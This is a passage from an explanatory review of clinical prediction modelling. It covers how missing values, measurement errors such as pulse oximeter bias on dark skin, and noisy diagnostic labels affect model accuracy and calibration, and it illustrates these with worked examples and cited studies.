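The guarantee also doesn't specify how many patients are enough. The learner has to predict one risk at exactly 2.2 and possibly a very different one at 2.1 and 2.3, and such jumps are hard to learn. It may also need a different rule for every pattern of gaps. With $d$ predictors there can be $2^d$ patterns, or more than a quadrillion for 50 predictors. According to *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to missing-data software, multiple imputation can predict better than methods with this long-run guarantee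 when data are limited.

The guarantee does not cover linear models. A logistic regression with one slope for lactate has to give a patient at 2.2 a risk between those of otherwise identical patients at 2.1 and 2.3, so it cannot treat 2.2 as a code for "not measured". If the outcome is a linear function of the predictors, the best prediction comes from replacing each missing predictor with its expected value, given everything known about the patient. In that case, filling in missing values more accurately does improve the prediction.

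Replacing a missing value with its expected value can mislead a model when the relationship between that predictor and risk is curved, even if the expected value is exactly right. For example, potassium is dangerous when it is very low or very high. If a patient's missing potassium is equally likely to be 2.5 or 6.5, the expected value is 4.5, which is normal. A model that uses 4.5 will rate the patient safe, although both possible values are dangerous. For one missing predictor, the error is roughly half the curvature of the risk function times the variance of the missing value. The error is therefore small when the risk function is nearly a straight line or when the other predictors accurately predict the missing value.

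Le Morvan and colleagues compared ways of handling missing values on simulated data with 50 predictors, half of the values missing, and 100,000 training rows. A neural network trained on data whose missing values were replaced with their expected values, calculated from the true distribution, came close to the best possible prediction in every setting, even though no continuous function can match it exactly. Among methods that did not need to know the true distribution, a network that learned to fill in missing values and predict the outcome at the same time performed best. When values were MNAR, adding indicators for missing values to mean filling or chained equations markedly improved predictions.

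### Does better filling give better predictions?

*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* put the question to real clinical data in 2022. It compared 12 methods on 13 prediction tasks from four databases, with the gaps that were actually there and up to 100,000 records for training. The learner was always gradient-boosted trees. The mean ranks, where 1 is best, included these:

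| Method | Without indicator | With indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Native handling | 4.3 | – |
| Mean | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Median | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Chained equations, one fixed value per gap | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the most similar patients | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Native handling, averaged over 100 resamples | 2.8 | – |
| Chained equations, averaged over 100 resamples | – | 2.6 |

Adding the missingness indicator helped every filling method, but filling with chained equations did no better than filling with the mean. Averaging models over resamples of the data helped considerably but took much more computing time. With 100,000 records, the top method took 369 processor-days per task, compared with 1.9 for native handling alone. In an extra experiment, mean filling combined with the indicator and averaging matched the top method, so the gain came mostly from averaging many models rather than from filling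 in more realistic values.

The differences behind these ranks are small. With 2,500 records and a correction for multiple comparisons, native handling was significantly better than only three of the other methods: mean filling without an indicator and both versions of similar-patient filling. Imputation also had little information to use, because on average only 12% of the predictors in the databases had correlations above 0.3. No method can recover lactate from pulse, for example, if the two are almost unrelated.

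The gaps in those databases were probably informative, so the experiment could not separate the benefit of filling them accurately from the benefit of knowing which values were missing. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, separated the two by deleting values completely at random, the most favourable case for imputation. They removed 20% or 50% of the values from 19 complete datasets, which were not specifically clinical (one concerns bicycle rentals). They then combined four filling methods with three learners, with and without indicators of which values were missing, and repeated each combination on ten random splits. For each learner and dataset, they measured how strongly more accurate filling was associated with more accurate prediction, using $R^2$, the share of variation explained, for both.

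When better filling raised the $R^2$ of the filled values, the $R^2$ of the predictions rose by a tenth as much, or less. For XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees and the strongest learner in the study, the ratio was about one fortieth at most. With 50% of values missing, going from the worst filling method to the best raised the $R^2$ of the filled values by about 0.3, which at that ratio would raise the $R^2$ of the predictions by about 0.0075. The link was stronger for a basic neural network, and more reliable when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with linear ones, as the theory predicts. In a second round with MNAR gaps, better filling on average worsened the predictions of the two stronger learners if they had no indicator of which values were missing. Mean filling leaves a recognisable trace of the gap, which a more realistic value hides.

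Adding an indicator of which values were missing improved predictions even when values were missing completely at random, so the indicator carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that it works as a switch, so the model doesn't have to learn the jumps at the filled values without help. In support of this, they shuffled the indicators within each row, which kept the number of gaps but not their location. Predictions got worse, except with XGBoost, where the shuffled columns made no difference.

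Filling in missing values accurately matters more when predictors are strongly correlated. Albu and colleagues simulated 4,000 patients with four useful predictors and removed about 30% of the values. They scored predictions by the Brier skill score, which is the proportional improvement in the Brier score over predicting the average risk for everyone. With predictor correlations of 0.1, no method noticeably beat filling in the mean. Several did worse because they fitted noise and produced values further from the truth than the mean. With correlations of 0.7, mean filling generally did worse than other methods when missingness did not depend on the outcome. In one regression model, mean filling scored 0.117 and missForestPredict scored 0.137.

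The ranking of methods reversed when missingness depended on the outcome. Mean filling was then the best or nearly the best method at both correlations, and sometimes beat a model trained and tested on complete data. In one case, a random forest scored 0.188 with mean-filled gaps and 0.148 on complete data, because the gaps themselves helped predict the outcome.

### Repeated measurements and neural networks

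In intensive care, missing values can also be estimated from the patient's own earlier values. Digitale and colleagues turned their records of children on ventilators into a complete dataset, then deleted values under five mechanisms and at three rates (about 10%, 18% and 36% of all cells). They made 20 datasets for each combination, 300 in total. They fitted every imputation method on the training data alone, without using the outcome. The main task was to predict whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later.

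Carrying the last observation forward gave the most accurate imputed values. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, it lowered the mean squared error by 0.41 compared with mean filling, while random-forest imputation lowered it by 0.33. It also generally gave the best predictions, but its average advantage over the other imputation methods was only 1.28%, and random-forest multiple imputation had a higher AUROC at the two lower rates of missingness. Mean filling and native handling, which require almost no computation, came close in balanced accuracy with boosted trees, but mean filling did less well with a linear model. The amount of missing data affected the results more than the missingness mechanism did.

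The study's design somewhat favours carrying the last value forward, the method that performed best. To have true values to compare with, the researchers first filled the real gaps, mostly by drawing a straight line between one measurement and the next. Carrying forward also performed best when they tested it on values that staff had measured. But values filled in along a straight line already move towards the next measurement, which is the value the method has to guess. The result also depends on frequent measurement, whereas in general practice the last observation may be two years old.

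Carrying the last recorded value forward is still a sensible method for a ward, where staff test stable patients less often. It was most accurate for variables that change slowly.

Deep learning has not replaced older imputation methods for tabular clinical data. In *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight strategies, four of them neural networks, on intensive care, breast cancer and COVID-19 data. They removed between 10% and 90% of values under all three missingness mechanisms, then predicted survival with a random forest and with logistic regression. MICE and missForest consistently recovered the missing values best. GAIN was the least accurate and the most erratic. When many values were missing from the breast cancer data, it imputed fewer than half of the categorical ones correctly.

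Most of these differences disappeared when the filled data were used for prediction. The ranking by AUROC changed with the rate of missingness, and MICE, missForest, median filling with or without an indicator, and two of the networks did not differ significantly. GAIN sometimes ranked fairly well with the random forest, but it was last in most settings with logistic regression. The differences disappeared partly because an average filling error weights all predictors equally. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in the most informative predictors harmed prediction far more than gaps elsewhere, even when the overall filling error was moderate.

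The study may underestimate the neural networks. It did not tune any method to its dataset, its largest dataset had 7,214 patients, and it gave two networks designed for time series a single snapshot of each patient. The study also found that imputation usually beat native handling, which seems to contradict the 2022 benchmark. However, the study compared a random forest on filled data with XGBoost on unfilled data, so the choice of model may explain the difference.

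For a large table and a flexible learner, it is reasonable to start with the learner's built-in handling of missing values, or with simple imputation plus a missingness indicator. A more elaborate method should be used only if it improves predictions on the data at hand enough to justify the extra work, which is more likely with a regression model and strongly correlated predictors.

### When indicators and submodels fail

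Pattern submodels have a strong argument in their favour. If $f_m$ is the submodel for pattern $m$ and $L$ measures the prediction error, the overall expected error is a weighted sum:

$$E(L) = \sum_m P(M=m)\; E\big(L(Y, f_m) \mid M=m\big)$$

Minimising each term therefore minimises the total, whatever caused the gaps. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume note that this does not hold for the AUROC, which compares patients across patterns. In their reanalysis of a study of 9,105 seriously ill patients, submodels generally predicted better than the alternatives, including multiple imputation.

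But each submodel learns from only some of the patients. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, used ten measures of physical stress to predict hospital admission among 707 patients, of whom 117 were admitted. Three of the measures were missing for at least 99% of patients. The patients had 16 patterns of missing measures, the largest shared by 243 patients and the smallest found in only one. Random-forest submodels looked best when tested on the patients they had learned from, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration slope of 1.04. In cross-validation, which tests each prediction on patients left out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.60 and the slope to −0.01. A slope of zero means the predicted risks had no relation to who was admitted. Performance fell less for simple summary scores, such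 as the proportion of available measures that were abnormal.

Indicators need fewer patients, but they don't always help either. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated 864 scenarios in which one of two important predictors had missing values. Indicators improved performance in some scenarios but worsened it when missingness depended on the outcome. Albu and colleagues, by contrast, found that such missingness can improve prediction. The results may differ because Sisk and colleagues also considered models whose users must supply every value. Groenwold's model with an indicator overestimated risk in the same situation. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation based on falls among older adults, found no overall benefit from indicators.

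### The same treatment from training to bedside

Developers should decide whether users may leave a value blank before choosing a method, because this determines whether the imputation may use the outcome. Standard advice for multiple imputation is to include the outcome. In the small table, that would pull Mrs Diallo's lactate towards 1.15, the average of the two "no sepsis" patients with a result, instead of the 2.0 that her pulse suggests. The hospital can't fill Mr Novak's gap in the same way because he has no label yet, so the model would receive a different kind of filled value from the kind it was trained on.

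The standard advice is to include the outcome in multiple imputation and leave it out of regression imputation. Sisk and colleagues found that this held when new patients must have complete data. When the hospital will impute missing values at the bedside, leaving the outcome out during development worked better, and regression imputation and missing-value indicators could slightly outperform multiple imputation. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, still describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation and the more stable choice, but says that a single regression-based value can perform well.

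Regression imputation is also much easier to put into practice than multiple imputation. In *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) explain that regression imputation needs a few stored equations, which a web page or hospital system can use to fill in a new patient's missing values and compute the risk. Multiple imputation usually requires adding the new patient to the original dataset and running the whole imputation again, which takes time and means the hospital has to keep the original patients' data secure wherever the model runs. A set of chained equations with fixed coefficients is a workable compromise. In the simulations in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, such equations performed almost the same as a set of submodels for patients with missing risk factors.

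A test of the model has to copy this procedure exactly, filling gaps in the test set with the values and equations from the training set, as for Mr Novak. If an analyst computes the mean lactate, or fits a missForest, on the whole dataset before splitting it, information from the test patients leaks into training, and the measured performance may be too optimistic. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found this fault in two published benchmarks of imputation methods. Another benchmark fitted one imputer on the training set and a second on the test set, which avoids the leak but creates a mismatch between the two sets. Suppose the mean lactate is 2.2 in the training set and 3.1 in the test set, where patients are sicker. A model that has learned to treat 2.2 as "not measured" would then treat an imputed 3.1 as a real, worrying result.

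The same rule applies to resampling. Developers with a single dataset often use the *bootstrap*. They draw many random samples of patients with replacement, rebuild the model on each, and use the results to estimate how much the original figure overstates the model's performance. Mi and colleagues argue that, for prediction, analysts must draw the samples first and impute within each. If they impute first, every patient's data influence the values filled in for the patients later used to test the model. Mi and colleagues give the example of a study whose original analysis imputed first. It included 3,532 women with breast cancer, 22% of whom were missing at least one predictor.

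### Values that are in the notes

A value missing from the table may still be elsewhere in the patient's record. Mr Novak's lactate might appear in a letter from the hospital that transferred him, or a nurse may have typed that he takes blood thinners even though the medication field is empty. Weavil and colleagues suggest having experts read some patients' charts to correct errors in the data. Large language models can answer questions about a document, which makes it feasible to search every patient's notes for missing values.

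Extracting a value in this way differs from imputation because someone did observe the value. Extraction can therefore fill MNAR gaps that no method could infer from the rest of the table. Asking a language model to estimate a lactate that nobody measured is imputation, and it has the same limits as chained equations, because one cannot tell from the record whether untested patients resemble tested ones.

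Extracting missing values from clinical notes can give a model information that would not be available when it makes a prediction. A discharge letter may mention a result from the day after the prediction was due, and a model trained on that result would perform better in testing than on the ward. Developers therefore need to know when each note was written. They also need to compare a sample of extracted values with what clinicians find in the same notes, checking separately the values the program reports and those it marks as absent. Patients with long histories have more notes to search, so extraction will probably fill more gaps for people whose records are already the fullest.

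## What do errors in recorded measurements do to predictions?

Wrong values are harder to spot than missing ones because they usually look correct, as Mrs Diallo's oxygen reading of 95% does. Measurement error can be random, with readings scattered around the true value, or systematic, with readings that tend to err in the same direction.

Some errors start in the device. A recall notice on the US Food and Drug Administration website, *Medical Device Correction Update Luna G3 BPAP System* (2026), concerns a breathing machine that may report wrong pressure statistics. Working sensors can also misread. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* lists poor blood flow, movement and severe anaemia as causes of false pulse oximeter readings, which become more likely as patients get sicker. In imaging, two scanners can show the same tissue at different brightness, and a model may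 misclassify the difference as disease.

People also introduce errors when they record data. If a nurse enters a weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms, the recorded weight is more than double the true one. If a doctor copies yesterday's note, including the blood pressure, a program that extracts data from the notes records the old reading as today's. Measurement methods also differ between research and routine care. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, point out that studies often average several standardised blood pressure readings, while clinics depart from the protocol when time or equipment is short.

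### How random error weakens a predictor

Let $X$ be a patient's true blood pressure and $W = X + U$ the recorded one, where the error $U$ averages zero and is unrelated to the true pressure and to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is $Y = \alpha + \beta X + \text{noise}$. A linear regression of $Y$ on the recorded pressure has the slope $\text{cov}(W,Y)/\text{var}(W)$. The error adds nothing to the numerator, which stays at $\beta\,\text{var}(X)$, but it inflates the denominator:

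$$\beta_W = \beta \times \frac{\text{var}(X)}{\text{var}(X) + \text{var}(U)}$$

If true blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the factor is 225 / (225 + 64) = 0.78, so the model learns about four fifths of the real effect. If another predictor, such as age, is correlated with blood pressure, the model attributes some of the lost effect to that predictor.

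The slope shrinks because high readings are more likely to contain upward errors. If the average blood pressure is 130 and both pressures and errors follow a normal distribution, patients with a recorded 160 have a true average of about 153. Their outcomes are those of people at 153, so the weaker slope is the right one for predicting from a recorded 160. It is wrong only for estimating the effect of blood pressure on the body, which is the problem statisticians have mostly worked on. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) notes that the literature has largely avoided prediction, and that some of the exceptions assume new patients will have error-free measurements.

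### Equal and unequal error

A model can therefore stay calibrated while noise makes it worse at ranking patients. In an invented example, a model predicts an outcome from blood pressure alone. Half of all patients have the outcome, and their true blood pressure averages 15 mmHg higher than the other patients', with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in each group. A precise cuff measures without error, and a noisy one has an error of 8 mmHg. The last column is for a patient whose reading is 30 mmHg above the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

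| Cuff in training | Cuff in use | AUROC in use | Calibration slope | Predicted v actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Precise | 0.76 | 1 | 88% v 88% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.73 | 1 | 83% v 83% |
| Precise | Noisy | 0.73 | 0.78 | 88% v 83% |
| Noisy | Precise | 0.76 | 1.28 | 83% v 88% |

A noisy blood-pressure cuff lowers the AUROC because its errors change the order in which the model ranks some patients, and no training method can recover the correct order. Calibration suffers only when the cuffs used in training and in practice differ in precision. A model trained on precise readings gives extreme readings too much weight on a ward with noisy cuffs, so its predictions there are too extreme. A model trained on noisy readings learns to give extreme readings less weight, which becomes too little if the hospital later buys more precise cuffs.

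Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing. With one predictor and equal measurement error in both samples, the AUROC was 0.700 in both and the calibration slope was 1.0. When the test measurements were noisier than the training ones, the AUROC fell from 0.745 in training to 0.655 in testing, and the slope was 0.38. When they were cleaner, the AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope was 3.1. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would think the model had improved and miss that its predicted risks were far too close to the average.

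These figures are on the severe side because the errors were large, with a standard deviation between half and twice that of the predictor. The blood pressure example is at the bottom of that range. Models with a second, consistently measured predictor were also less affected. A constant shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every test measurement left the AUROC unchanged but made the model overestimate risk.

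A model can change how carefully doctors measure, as well as which patients they test. Luijken and colleagues suggest that doctors may measure the model's predictors more carefully in patients they worry about. Halving the variance of the measurement error in patients with the outcome, in the test data only, raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.730 and the calibration slope to 1.29.

*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* extended the simulations to models that predict survival time. The AUROC was 0.74 when predictors were measured the same way in the development and validation data, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 when they were measured differently. In the worst scenarios, the model's predictions were less accurate than assigning everyone the average risk.

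There is less evidence from real hospitals. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* describes a dataset in which sites used different methods to measure D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, and the marker's estimated effect varied substantially between sites. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that researchers testing models at other hospitals should consider new measurement practices as well as new patients.

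### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

An error that is the same for everyone, in training and in use, can be harmless. If every oximeter read three percentage points too high, a model would learn to treat a reading of 95% as a true value of 92%. But real oximeters read higher on some patients than on others with the same oxygen saturation. The device shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment makes the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen.

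Researchers measure how often pulse oximeters miss a dangerously low oxygen level by comparing their readings with arterial blood samples taken at about the same time. At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, among readings of 92 to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The gap was smaller in hospitalised children, at 9.6% and 5.8%, according to *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*.

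Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a light meter because race is a poor proxy for skin colour. They tested five fingertip oximeters, which the English health service had handed out for home use during the pandemic, on 903 intensive care patients. For the same true saturation, readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But when the true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters gave falsely reassuring readings above 94% in 7.6 to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on dark skin than on light skin.

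Such a small shift matters because many readings lie close to the threshold. If a patient's true saturation is 92% and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of readings will exceed 94%. If the readings centre on 93.5% instead, about 40% will. The standard measure of an oximeter's accuracy combines shift and scatter. Martin and colleagues found that scatter dominated this measure so heavily that it showed no consistent difference by skin tone. They caution that their results may not apply to hospital-grade devices. They also cite a study of 400 patients that found no effect of skin tone, though it relied on subjective assessments of skin colour.

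The consequences for patients are harder to establish. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than other patients, but that there was too little evidence to say whether the harm differs by race.

A model that uses oximeter readings learns how much risk a reading of 95% carries from all its training patients. If most of them have light skin, it will underestimate the risk for Mrs Diallo, whose oxygen saturation is really 89% when the oximeter reads 95%. *We have been auditing the wrong layer* reports an experiment on 163,396 paired readings that compared two models, one trained with oximeter values and the other with blood-sample values but otherwise identical data. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3% too high, the sensitivity for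 predicting death was 0.63 with the blood values and 0.59 with the oximeter values, so the oximeter model missed four more of every hundred deaths. The loss is probably modest because the other predictors also carry signs of illness, and a model that relied mainly on oxygen would lose more sensitivity.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each race would not solve the problem. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeters overstated saturation by an average of 2.60 points in Black patients, 2.47 in Asian patients and 1.71 overall, but the racial gap widened at lower readings. Subtraction also does not reduce the scatter in the readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covered American veterans' hospitals, found that readings in Black patients were less precise and more biased.

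The US FDA has not yet finalised stricter guidance on testing pulse oximeters across skin tones. In 2013 it recommended that manufacturers test the devices on people with diverse skin tones, but only 25% of its clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review, a trade magazine. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft, would raise the standard by recommending tests on at least 150 people and setting limits on how far the error may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues object that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points, the upper end of what they found, and so would allow devices that miss low oxygen much more often in some groups than in others. Many oximeters sold in pharmacies and online fall outside the draft because their makers market them for general wellness, as MedTech Dive reported.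 *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming fiscal year, which means the agency will publish it only if resources permit.

### Finding and reducing measurement error

Simple checks catch gross mistakes, though they would not flag Mrs Diallo's 95%. A range check flags an adult weight of 7 kg, and a consistency check flags a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one or a height that drops by 20 cm between visits. A cluster of weights at about 2.2 times the usual values suggests that they were recorded in pounds, and the analyst can convert them instead of deleting them. Strict limits can remove real patients, usually very sick ones. A body temperature of 27 °C is probably a typing error on a general ward but not in someone rescued from the snow.

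Repeat measurements can be used to estimate the size of random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, two readings of an unchanged patient differ with a standard deviation of 11.3 mmHg, and half the variance of that difference is the error variance, 64. Averaging four readings divides the error variance by four and raises the shrinkage factor from 0.78 to 0.93, provided the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, such as that of a cuff that always reads high. Predictions also become miscalibrated if only the training readings are averaged. In the example with the two cuffs, a model trained on averages of four noisy readings and used on single ones would have a calibration slope of 0.83.

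Dealing with systematic error requires a *calibration substudy*, in which some patients get both the routine measurement and a more accurate one. Analysts then estimate the expected true value for each recorded value. Software such as the R package in *mecor* (2021) uses such data to correct the slopes of linear regressions. This correction can make a prediction model's predictions worse. If developers restore the full effect of blood pressure but the ward enters raw readings from a noisy cuff, they recreate the situation in the third row of the table. They should either leave the slope uncorrected or first convert each new reading to its expected true value. The substudy also has to include enough patients from every group whose errors may differ.

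Developers who have precise training data but expect noisy readings on the ward can add simulated noise to the training values. The model then learns the weaker slope, which corrects its calibration but does not recover the lost AUROC. The same idea can help with text. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) replaced medical terms in research papers and measured how far the F1 score of a program that classifies them fell. The drop was 0.095 after ordinary training and 0.067 after training that hid or altered words. Those were published papers, and clinical notes contain other kinds of error. Random noise also would not prepare a model for systematic errors, such as those of oximeters that read high on dark skin.

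Several recent studies deliberately corrupt test data to see how well models withstand errors. *ASD-Bench* (2026) added random noise to the predictors of models for autism. Transformers, a type of neural network, lost about 24% of their performance. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules, scored between 0.920 and 0.954 for robustness in three groups of patients, against 0.837 for a tuned XGBoost model. But AdaBoost's predicted risks were off by 0.157 to 0.302 on average, while XGBoost's were off by 0.022. Models shouldn't be chosen for robustness alone, because a model that ignored its inputs would be perfectly robust. *FlagGAM* (2026) corrupted 25% or 50% of the numerical values in a heart disease dataset and two non-medical ones. It likewise warns that the model whose AUROC drops least may not have the highest AUROC afterwards.

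The type of error added to recordings can also change how models rank. *TRACE* (2026) tested programs that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms, using random noise, missing leads, and a slow drift like the one breathing causes. Only the drift changed the ranking of models trained in the same way. With drift added to one public dataset, the TRACE model had an average F1 score of 52 out of 100 across diagnoses. It scored higher than four standard models but lower than two that had first learned from unlabelled recordings, which both stayed above 56. A routine filter removes such drift, so these results show how the models would perform without that filter.

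Developers can also use corrupted data to choose between models that perform equally well on clean data. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) adds noise only to the predictors in the validation set (the patients set aside for comparing models). It does not flip any labels, because that would penalise the better model more for having made more correct predictions.

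## How wrong are clinical labels, and what does a model learn from them?

Mrs Diallo's label was wrong because her discharge codes left out her sepsis. How often labels are wrong depends on where they come from.

### Where labels come from

Developers often take labels from the diagnosis codes used for billing. These codes can be wrong because the patient described the symptoms badly, the doctor got the diagnosis wrong, or the coder didn't see the pathology report. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that checked codes against another source, most often the patient's chart. In the middle half of the results, sensitivity ranged from 44.0% to 91.4% and specificity from 90.0% to 99.6%. Codes therefore often miss a disease the patient has, and less often record one the patient doesn't have. Some of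 the apparent errors may be mistakes in the source used for checking, which the reviewers rated at high risk of bias in 45% of the studies.

How many patients a label misses also depends on which codes the analyst uses. *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes* reports that in eight Ontario hospitals, a diabetes code listed as the main diagnosis identified 80.3% of patients with diabetes, while a code in any position identified 95.9%.

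Coding habits also differ between hospitals. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, such as anaemia and kidney injury. At a children's hospital in Toronto, blood tests showed at least moderate anaemia in 28.7% of admissions, but only 1.6% had a code for anaemia. For children's admissions at Stanford, the figures were 38.3% and 17.2%. Across all comparisons, codes had an average sensitivity of 20% and specificity of 98%. Sensitivity was low partly because a doctor may see no reason to record a slightly abnormal result as a diagnosis. Still, a model trained on both hospitals' codes would learn that children in Toronto seldom have anaemia.

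Labels can also come from a program that applies text rules, searching clinical notes or reports for certain words. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of the CheXpert labeller, which derives labels for 14 findings from radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues note in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) that such rules misread double negatives and phrases like "possible pneumonia". Large language models handle these better. The paper cites a test in which an early model, GPT-4, agreed with experts on 95–98% of cancer findings in CT reports. But both methods label the report rather than the image, so they repeat the radiologist's errors.

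Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026), in *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, used rules to label which of two events in a discharge summary came first. The rules look for expressions such as "yesterday", convert them to dates and compare the dates. A physician checked 200 labels and judged 40 of them wrong (20%, 95% confidence interval 15.0% to 26.1%). Yet six language models trained on such labels reached average F1 scores of 92–97% on new patients from the same dataset. The test labels came from the same rules, so a model could score highly by reproducing the rules' mistakes. If a fifth of the test labels were also wrong, a model that matched all of them would be wrong a fifth of the time.

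Polisetty and Godavarthi also reviewed 120 cases in which a model disagreed with the label. They attributed 72 mainly to possible label errors and another 42 to text-processing problems, such as a laboratory value that the rules had wrongly treated as a date.

Labels from an expert who reads the image or chart directly avoid these problems but introduce others. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of daily work and that two readers disagree in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. A panel vote can correct one member's error, but not an error that most members share. Labels based on a later test, such as a blood count, depend less on judgement, but someone still has to decide which results are abnormal. Guo and colleagues point out that the same platelet count could be normal at one hospital and abnormal at another. Test-based labels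 also exist only for patients whom someone chose to test.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Researchers often measure agreement between two labellers with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases they agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. If two doctors each call 10% of patients septic at random, they will agree on 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their real agreement is 91%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two labellers.

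Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is often well below 0.5 in medicine. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites values of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions. It also reports an experiment on how such disagreement affects models trained on clinicians' labels.

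Eleven consultants independently graded 60 hourly records, chosen at random from an intensive care unit in Glasgow, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, oxygen saturation, mean arterial pressure and heart rate. Agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. One consultant gave grade C to two records and grade E to six, while another gave C to 22 and E to one.

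The researchers then trained a random forest on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). Other learning algorithms gave comparable results. All 11 models had learned from the same 60 records, so the disagreement came mostly from the grades, although with so few records, a few different grades can change a model substantially.

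Developers commonly settle such disagreements by majority vote. To test this, Sylolypavan and colleagues counted A as correct for patients who left alive, E as correct for those who died, and everything else as wrong. A model trained on the majority's grades had an F1 score of 0.254. They then measured the "learnability" of each consultant's grades, or how well a model could reproduce them in cross-validation, and kept only the consultants with an F1 score above 0.7. A model trained on the majority grades of this smaller group scored 0.438 and beat almost all of the models trained on a single consultant's grades. They recommend checking learnability before seeking a consensus.

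The evidence for this advice is weak. Grading every patient A would have scored 0.5, more than either vote, because half of the patients left alive. The consultants were grading how ill patients were, not predicting who would leave or die within the hour, so the smaller group may have done better simply because it used A and E more readily. When predictions were averaged over five hours and the cut-offs were more lenient, it did only slightly better. Learnable grades also aren't necessarily right, since a model could perfectly learn the grades of a consultant who gave every patient a C.

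The study also gives some reason to doubt that developers can rely on one "super expert". Models trained on more learnable consultants' grades did not reliably perform better on the Bern data (the correlation was 0.51). This is a weak test, because the records were anonymous and nobody knew which consultants were the most senior.

### From true risk to recorded risk

The effect of wrong labels depends on how the errors arise. Label noise is *random* if every label has the same chance of being wrong, for example when an annotator presses the wrong key. It is *class-dependent* if that chance differs between patients with and without the disease, for example when coders omit sepsis more often than they wrongly add it. It is *case-dependent* if the chance also varies with other features of the case, for example when radiologists make most of their mistakes on faint shadows.

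Let $p$ be a patient's true risk, $a$ the chance that a true negative gets a positive label, and $b$ the chance that a true positive gets a negative label. A patient can get a positive label by having the disease and not being missed, which has probability $(1-b)p$, or by not having it and being labelled by mistake, which has probability $a(1-p)$. The recorded risk $p'$ is the sum:

$$p' = (1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)p$$

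*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the formula also holds when $a$ and $b$ vary from patient to patient. A flexible model trained on enough noisy labels will learn $p'$ instead of $p$.

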